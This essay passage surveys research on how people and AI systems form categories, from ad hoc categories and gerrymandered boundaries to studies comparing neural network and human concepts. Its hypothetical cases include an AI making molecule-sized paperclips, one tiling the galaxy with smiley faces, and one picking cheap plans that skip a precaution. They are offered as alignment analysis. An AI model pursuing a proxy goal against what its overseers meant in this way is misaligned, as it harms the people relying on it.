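The story made little difference for common categories, but the ad hoc ones became obvious only when people knew the goal. Barsalou suggests that this is useful, since thinking of emergency firewood every time we saw a chair would be distracting.

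An ad hoc category can become as familiar as a common one with repeated use. For example, someone who often goes camping soon develops a settled category of things to take. So how firmly people remember a category seems to depend more on how often they use it than on whether it reflects correlations in the world.

In Barsalou's earlier studies of ad hoc categories, a member's overall resemblance to the other members was unrelated to how typical people thought it was. Typicality depended instead on the properties that mattered for the goal. For "things not to eat on a diet", people rated foods with more calories as more typical. Barsalou's explanation is that people give every property irrelevant to the goal a weight of zero.

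If a dieter compares foods by calories alone, the foods to avoid lie together at one end, and a single cut-off separates them from the rest. This boundary is simple, but the density may have no gap there, and the dieter still has to decide how many calories are too many.

These results come from a small selection of categories, and Barsalou does not claim that the findings apply to all ad hoc categories. Some of the categories studied, such as "things that can float", are defined by a single property more than by a goal.

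### Explanations instead of similarity

In 1985, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't hold a category together, because to judge it we must already know which features count and how much each matters. They proposed that concepts belong to *intuitive theories*, systems of linked concepts that people use to explain and predict events. In their best-known example, someone jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, and onlookers conclude that the person is drunk. Probably no one would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people, but being drunk would explain the jump.

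Yudkowsky's *Unnatural Categories* (2008) gives an example in which physical similarity cannot distinguish two categories. People might call an object a chair if someone carved it, but call a molecularly identical object "a rock shaped like a chair" if nobody did. The two objects occupy the same point in any space of physical properties and differ only in their histories.

The causal stories in Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson's sorting experiments give the argument some support. The families were already well separated, so the stories seem to have given people a reason to consider several features together. This shows that explanations influence grouping, but not that they hold every category together. Critics also object that "what holds a concept together" combines different questions, such as what makes a concept informative and what makes it refer to certain things.

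Explanations and density conflict less than they appear to. Suppose doctors discover that patients with the same symptoms have one of two different illnesses. The patients form one cluster in a space of symptoms, but two if we add the causes and their responses to treatment. Explanations often work by identifying hidden features like these. If the symptoms are independent of one another given the cause, the cause is also a mediator in Wentworth and Lorell's sense.

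However, density can't explain how the onlookers in the pool example classify the swimmer from a single observation, without ever having seen a cluster of drunk people in wet clothes. They can do this because they know how alcohol affects judgement. That knowledge relies on other concepts, so a learner needs some categories before it can have theories that produce new ones.

### Judging a category by its predictions

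Zack Davis, another writer on rationality, denies that people may draw a category boundary wherever it suits them, even if a purpose can determine which features matter. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021) treats a category as a model used to make predictions, and scores it by *expected squared error*, the average squared difference between the best guess and the true value.

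Suppose a number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, with an expected squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is at most 4 lowers the error to 1.25, but learning whether it is odd or even lowers it only to 5. Each answer provides one bit of information, and both rules are simple to state. The first rule is more useful to someone who cares about size because it groups numbers of similar size.

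Davis then imagines a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which have none of these properties. A few objects fit neither description. The table compares the natural categories with gerrymandered versions with irregular boundaries.

| Features that count | Error before sorting | Error with natural categories | Error with gerrymandered categories |
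|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness, egg shape, vanadium | 13.63 | 1.38 | 4.12 |
| Egg shape, vanadium | 6.94 | 0.69 | 1.81 |

Someone who doesn't care about colour can leave out blueness, as in the second row. Davis considers this the legitimate way for values to affect categories. Values influence the choice of features and distance measure, and the data then determine which categories predict best.

Suppose an engineer at the factory owns part of the firm that supplies the objects, and the factory pays $2 for each object labelled a blegg and $1 for each one labelled a rube. If we subtract the supplier's revenue from the error, the gerrymandered categories score better. Davis argues that using them is a form of deception, because the labels partly serve to get other people to act in the engineer's interest.

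Davis supports this with an example in which a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones. In one version, the seller lies and writes "60 gold, 20 silver" on the receipt. In the other, the seller writes the same thing truthfully, after redefining "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. If the buyer in the first version knows that a third of the bars sold as gold turn out to be silver, both buyers should expect the same metal when they read the receipt. Davis concludes that the redefinition has the same effect as the lie.

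The comparison shows that redefining a word can destroy as much information as lying. But if the buyer fully understands the new definition, the receipt is only less informative, and it seems wrong to say the seller has deceived anyone. Davis's charge is much stronger when listeners still rely on the old meaning, as when a factory calls someone who sorts objects a "Vice President of Sorting" without changing the job.

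People can also have honest reasons to put a boundary where it predicts little at first. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nothing about them changes sharply that day. A shared line lets everyone follow the same rule. Once the law exists, being 18 predicts who may vote, much as being a sparg predicts which rocks end up in the yard.

Davis has conceded that squared error is a standard but *ad hoc* choice, and that there is no proof it is the right measure. Entropy, by contrast, is the only measure of information that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, apart from the choice of unit. In the example with eight numbers, the result depends mostly on which feature we record. If we record only whether a number is odd (1) or even (0), the initial error is 0.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even removes all of this error, while learning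 whether it is at most 4 removes none. Davis hopes that a deeper theorem about conditional independence will explain why distance in a feature space is so often a good guide, and natural latents are one attempt to provide such a theorem.

### Boundaries that follow human values

*Unnatural Categories* considers cases in which a purpose is hard to state. Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for categories whose boundaries depend sensitively on exactly what someone values. (Davis uses "unnatural" for gerrymandered categories.)

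The essay begins with poison, a category that would be very hard to work out from chemistry alone. Hemlock and cyanide are poisons and carrots and water are not, and this becomes fairly simple to describe if we record what a normal dose does to a person. Davis adds that theobromine, which is in chocolate, is safe for people in ordinary amounts but can kill dogs. A chemist who knew nothing about human bodies would have no reason to draw the boundary where we do.

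So far, the purpose has only added a feature that anyone can test. Yudkowsky then compares a poison that destroys one kidney with a poison that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing in hospital. Yudkowsky says people call only the second one fatal partly because they care much more about brains than kidneys. The example isn't entirely convincing, because losing most of the brain also changes a person's behavior far more, so someone interested only in prediction would distinguish the poisons too. Partial brain damage is a better example because its effects vary by degree, and no experiment can show where the person ceases to exist unless people first agree on which facts matter.

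This creates a problem for anyone who tries to teach such a category by example. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who wants an AI to fill the universe with paperclips. The programmer shows it paperclips and near misses such as staples, and it learns to sort new objects correctly. It then makes paperclips the size of molecules, which the programmer would have rejected but never thought to include among the examples. An office worker could settle a doubtful case by checking whether the object holds papers together, but that test doesn't help if the programmer values paperclips for their own sake. Telling the AI to ask the programmer doesn't obviously solve the problem either, because the AI would need the right boundaries for "ask" and "me".

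In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky returns to a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed basing an AI's goals on recognising human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would never make such an obvious mistake. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also objects that Yudkowsky confuses the proposal's general framework with one simple kind of neural network.

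Hibbard is right that a capable system could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but the system's goal may not depend on that distinction. Suppose the rule "contains a smile shape" takes 100 bits to state, and "shows a person who is happy in the way we value" takes 1,000. If all the training examples fit both rules, a simplicity prior favours the smile shape by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰. A million more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change this factor, because both rules would fit them too.

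Only examples on which the rules disagree can help the learner choose between them. If recording each exception to the short rule takes 20 bits, the two rules have equal total lengths after 45 exceptions. But if the exceptions are all microscopic smiley faces, the learner can add "and at least a centimetre wide" to the short rule, which takes perhaps 15 bits. The amended rule covers every exception but still doesn't involve happiness.

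The argument depends on the longer rule really being long for the learner. It would be much weaker if human values were a natural abstraction, a possibility discussed in the next section.

### Whether purposes are a third ingredient

In most of these cases, a purpose changes the features and their weights, and density and simplicity then determine the categories as before. The collector's habits make location informative, a diet gives calories all the weight, and concern for human health adds the effects of a dose as a feature. Choosing features already required something beyond density, so these cases don't require anything new.

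The relative harm of different mistakes can move a category boundary even when the features and scales stay the same. Suppose two equally common kinds of mushroom differ on one measurement. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for the poisonous kind and 4 for the edible kind. A cut-off at 2, where the density between the peaks is lowest, gives the fewest mistakes. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 100 times as bad as throwing away an edible one, the best cut-off for "safe to eat" is about 3.15. This boundary is just as simple, but the density there is about 2.6 times as high.

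A learner who can keep track of probabilities and weigh the harm of each possible mistake every time can keep two categories, poisonous and edible, and consider the harm only when deciding what to do with a doubtful mushroom. But a parent who teaches a child the single word "safe" has to consider the harm when deciding which mushrooms the word covers. We could also treat expected harm as one more feature, but to calculate it we would need to know how bad each mistake would be, which we can't learn from the distribution of mushrooms.

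## Judging whether an AI system's concepts match human ones

Suppose a greengrocer who sells only oranges and lemons identifies lemons by their elongated shape, while a sorting machine identifies them by their yellow colour. The two rules give different results only for unripe lemons, which are elongated but green. If unripe lemons make up 1% of the stock, the rules agree 99% of the time. If the grocer switches to an orchard that picks early, and the share of unripe lemons rises to 30%, agreement falls to 70%, although neither rule has changed.

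Two concepts that differ only on a region containing a share p of the cases agree on 1 − p of them. That share depends on where the cases come from, so agreement measured on cases from one source may not hold for another. Differences on rare cases are also easy to miss. A random sample of 100 fruit from the original stock has a 37% chance of containing no unripe lemons, and it takes about 300 fruit to reduce that chance to 5%.

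### What shared data can settle

Two learners who see many cases from the same population and measure the same features on the same scales will estimate nearly the same densities wherever cases are common. They should therefore agree about typical lemons and typical dogs, but density gives no basis for predicting whether they will agree about regions that neither has seen. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) similarly argues that, for networks trained on labelled examples, the best possible answer is defined only for inputs with a density above zero, and the network has to extrapolate everywhere else.

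Wentworth has argued that data should overwhelm an extremely wide range of priors. Suppose the machine's prior favours the colour rule by 2³⁰ to 1, the shape rule is correct, and 10% of the labels it learns from are wrong. Each labelled unripe lemon then favours the shape rule by about 2.5 bits on average, so about a dozen cancel the prior. If 1% of the stock is unripe lemons, that takes about 1,200 fruit, which is very little data for a modern AI system. But if the grocer never stocks unripe lemons, even a billion fruit won't change the odds.

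When two learners agree about cases that neither has seen, the agreement must come from shared inductive biases. A simplicity prior can produce this agreement if the same descriptions are short for both learners.

### How much people agree with one another

People don't fully share their concepts either. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person compared one animal with 36 pairs of other animals, or one American politician with 36 pairs of other politicians. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

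The researchers then grouped people who had given similar answers, using a prior that favours fewer groups, much like the one in Anderson's model. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. People were largely unaware of these differences, and typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful.

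Marti and colleagues also report that the average agreement between two people was 50%, which is hard to interpret. When a question has two possible answers, two people drawn from a large group must match at least about half the time on average, yet agreement on some words was as low as 33%.

These versions are patterns of similarity judgements, and people who disagree about what a finch most resembles may all agree that it is a bird. But if a concept had five equally common versions, an AI system that matched one perfectly would match only a fifth of the population. A fair test therefore compares human–AI agreement with agreement between people on the same questions, rather than with 100%.

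### Ways of comparing concepts

Researchers can compare a system's concepts with human ones in several ways, each of which can miss important differences.

| What they compare | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|
| Labels on typical cases | Different answers on rare cases |
| Errors on odd cases | Different reasons for the same error |
| Judgements of similarity | Where each learner draws the boundary |
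| Internal representations | Whether the shared structure affects behaviour |
| Behaviour after a change of distribution | Differences that only some other change would reveal |

In the greengrocer's shop, the rules would agree perfectly in a test on ripe fruit. Adding unripe lemons would show the difference between them, but someone would have to think of doing so.

### Language models and typical members

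*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 40 language models group words with how people do. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from three classic psychological studies by Rosch and others. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which is a point in a feature space. The researchers grouped these points with k-means, using as many groups as there were human categories.

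A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means the groupings are identical. The models averaged about 0.45 with embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 with those from each model's best layer. Size mattered less than design, as BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. In one model tracked through training, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

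The models matched people much less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the embedding of "robin" to lie closer to that of "bird". For most models, this closeness correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings of typicality, and the best correlations were around 0.4. A low correlation means that this distance doesn't track typicality, but the model might still pick the robin as the more typical bird if asked.

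Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by adding the number of bits it carries about its items to the average squared distance between items and the centres of their groups, and the models' groups get lower totals than the human categories. But the models' groups come from k-means, which chooses groups to make those squared distances small, so the comparison favours them. The study also left out the strongest commercial models because their makers don't release the embeddings.

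Even a close match would have two possible explanations. A learner without human text might form the same categories, or the language model might have learned them from text that people wrote, because human categories help predict human writing. For example, a model could learn the category "furniture" from the way people use the word, whether or not other learners would find it.

Similarity judgements pose another problem, because researchers often adjust a network's features to fit people's answers before measuring the match. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examines this practice using networks' representations of 1,854 images and people's choices of the odd one out among such images. Before adjustment, the distances between images in one network typically correlated only 0.2 to 0.5 with those in another. Fitting each network to the human choices made the networks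 closely resemble one another. Much of the agreement after fitting may therefore come from the human answers, not from what the network had learned.

### Mistakes on unusual pictures

AI safety writers Donald Hobson and Rohin Shah drew opposite conclusions from the mistakes that image-recognition networks make. Hobson argued that if categories come from the world and not from the learner, networks that match human accuracy on ImageNet should also make the mistakes humans make. Their mistakes were mostly different, although some were understandable, such as mistaking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion.

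Shah replied that the same networks were far worse than people at other visual tasks. Their simpler features, such as detectors for edges and curves, made sense to people, and only the more complex ones were strange. Shah argued that ImageNet is such a narrow test that a network can do well on it with bad concepts. Hobson answered that if the networks' concepts were merely worse than adults', young children should have similarly bad ones. If networks and children had different concepts but were equally able, more than one set of concepts would work.

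In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 networks alongside macaques, American adults and children, and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group in Bolivia. Each had to match a picture to a sample by similarity of meaning, regularity of shape or, in the most abstract task, relations between things. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of adults, as did the monkeys'. Yet the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of all the human groups. Li and colleagues suggest that unhumanlike networks may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution, which is closer to Shah's view. Qiu and Leong's comparison suggests otherwise, because the children in their study did best on shape and the networks did best on size.

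The task about regular shapes shows how an inductive bias can make learners respond differently to the same pictures. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people and monkeys looked for the odd one out among four-sided figures. The figures ranged from squares to shapes with no parallel sides or right angles. People made more errors as the shapes became less regular, but regularity did not affect the performance of monkeys or a standard vision network. A square can be described briefly by its equal sides and right angles, but this helps only a learner that represents shapes in those terms. As its title says, the 2023 paper found that networks can reproduce the human bias when researchers constrain them to use relations.

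If Shah is right, networks' mistakes should become more like those of humans as the networks improve at a wider range of tasks. Researchers can check this using *error consistency*, which measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy alone would predict. If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures. If they do so on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

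*LAION-C* (2025) tested recent vision models on pictures with unusual distortions. The best models matched or beat people, but error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4. So better performance had not reliably made the models more like people, which supports Hobson's view.

Human judgments are a less reliable standard when images are severely distorted. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on moderately and severely distorted images. The level of agreement among people was fairly consistent across types of moderate distortion, but varied much more across types of severe distortion. The study also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Among people, this agreement fell sharply under severe distortion. For some distortions, models that combine vision and language shared especially many wrong answers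 with people. Training on words as well as pictures may therefore bring a system's mistakes closer to human ones, as Shah's argument suggests.

A model can also reach a correct answer using different evidence than a person would. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined how a decade of models described pictures. Newer models had largely stopped making several kinds of error, such as misidentifying objects. The one kind that remained significant suggests that they sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Such a model could describe thousands of ordinary scenes as a person would but fail when the part it relies on changes, as in shortcut learning.

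### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Comparing internal representations might reveal agreement that doesn't show in behaviour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind what we perceive.

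Huh and colleagues' main test uses Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model places nearest. They then find the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption, and count how many of these captions belong to the ten pictures. More capable language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from the maximum of 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

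Part of their explanation is a theorem about learners that distinguish pairs of events that occur close together from random pairs. In an idealised world, such learners all arrive at the same measure of similarity between events a and b, apart from a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This is pointwise mutual information, the score MacLellan and colleagues' program uses to choose categories, applied here to pairs of events. The theorem requires every observation to preserve all the information about the event, but most photographs and captions don't. For example, a picture can't fully express a belief in free speech, and a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse.

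The theorem describes what learners may converge on, but a very large network could still fit the same data in many ways. Huh and colleagues therefore also rely on simplicity. They suggest that networks tend to find simple solutions and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks, narrowing the range of likely solutions. They add that training on more tasks rules out more solutions, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best one.

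The argument from simplicity works only for learners that find the same solutions simple. Networks with similar designs and training methods may well do so, but that is little reason to expect people to. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### How much of the convergence is real

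Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a network, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best match can score high by chance.

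To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the similarities among items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances.

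In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes two things at once, because the overall measures also use distances and the neighbour measure doesn't. They therefore built an overall measure that doesn't use distances either. For each model, they link the closest two items, then the next closest, skipping any two that are already connected, until all the items are connected. These are the same links that single linkage makes as it builds its tree. The measure is the share of links that two models have in common. Agreement was again higher for more capable models, and the correlation with the neighbour measure across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

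Agreement weakened when the distances also had to match. When a 10% difference in distance reduced the credit for a shared link to 39%, the models kept only 39% of their agreement about neighbours and 35% of their agreement about links. Some loss was inevitable because this test penalises fairly small differences. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. For categories, the result is mixed because models can share much of the order in which things join into groups without sharing the distances that determine densities.

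All these tests used 1,024 pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such a small set can reveal only coarse agreement. If a set has just two pictures of cars, both models will probably pair them because no other picture is closer. In a larger set, the vision model's closest match may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

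When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one match per hundred neighbours. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this fall. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models still agreed about broad regions. Better language models and more detailed captions did not eliminate the disagreement about fine detail, and the earlier trend towards more agreement levelled off for recent language models.

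This is roughly what we would expect if density shapes categories. Broad categories such as cars and birds have many members and wide gaps around them, so models with different inputs can find the same groups. Finer groupings depend more on which features a model receives and how it weights them. But these tests compare networks with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about human categories.

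Models can also have similar representations of unfamiliar cases because they all miss the same distinctions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, accurate models had similar representations, while weak models' representations differed. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information.

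Equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical and computational study, found groups of networks that performed equally well but differed in how similar their members' representations were. One group could outperform another even though its members' representations were less similar.

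### Concepts in single neurons

Another approach is to look for a human concept in a particular part of a network. Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether a part represents a concept. The part should be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part should affect the predictions that depend on the concept. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but don't store them in individual neurons.

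Freiesleben also discusses researchers who are more confident about individual neurons. Olah and colleagues (2020) looked for inputs that most strongly activate particular neurons, and concluded that single neurons store separate concepts. Bau and colleagues (2017) believed that researchers could eventually break networks down into hierarchies of concepts, from shapes and colours to objects and scenes. Freiesleben objects that these neurons often respond only weakly to their supposed concepts and don't play the matching role in predictions. Some neurons also respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

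Even if a neuron responds to a single, understandable concept, the boundary of that concept may differ from the human one. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "lemon" after looking at 20 cases in which it was active. If the neuron treats 1% of such cases differently from people, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 shows the difference. The chance is higher if the researcher looks only at the cases that activate the neuron most, since these are likely to be typical lemons. The label is a good start, but someone would still have to test the neuron on unusual cases, such as green lemons and yellow limes.

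### Consequences for AI alignment

Small differences between concepts matter more when a system acts on its concepts, because its actions can change which cases come up. Suppose people and an AI system consider the same 50% of the available plans safe, but the system also accepts another 1% that people would reject. A test on random plans would find 99% agreement. If the system picks at random from the plans it considers safe, people will reject its choice about 2% of the time. But if it picks the cheapest, and the disputed plans are cheap because they skip a precaution, people may reject nearly every choice.

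Hobson raised a related concern that people would find a system hard to understand if a third of its concepts were worse than ours, a third about the same and a third better, even though its average level was human. Shah thought that concepts beyond ours would probably need data or computing power that people lack, and that an AI system would face similar limits. This argument is less reassuring for systems that train on far more text than anyone could read.

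Wentworth distinguishes the things people value from human values themselves. He puts the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but is less certain about human values, partly because values differ so much between cultures. For example, people from different cultures may have roughly the same concept of liberty and still disagree about how much of it to give up for safety.

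If Wentworth is right about the things people value, an AI system could learn what people mean by liberty largely from the structure of the world and human behaviour. This would make it easier to instruct the system about liberty, and would weaken the worry that the boundary of every such category can be explained only by human values. The system would still need to learn how to weigh liberty against other things, and people disagree about that too. It would also need a reason to act on what it had learned, which a shared concept does not provide.
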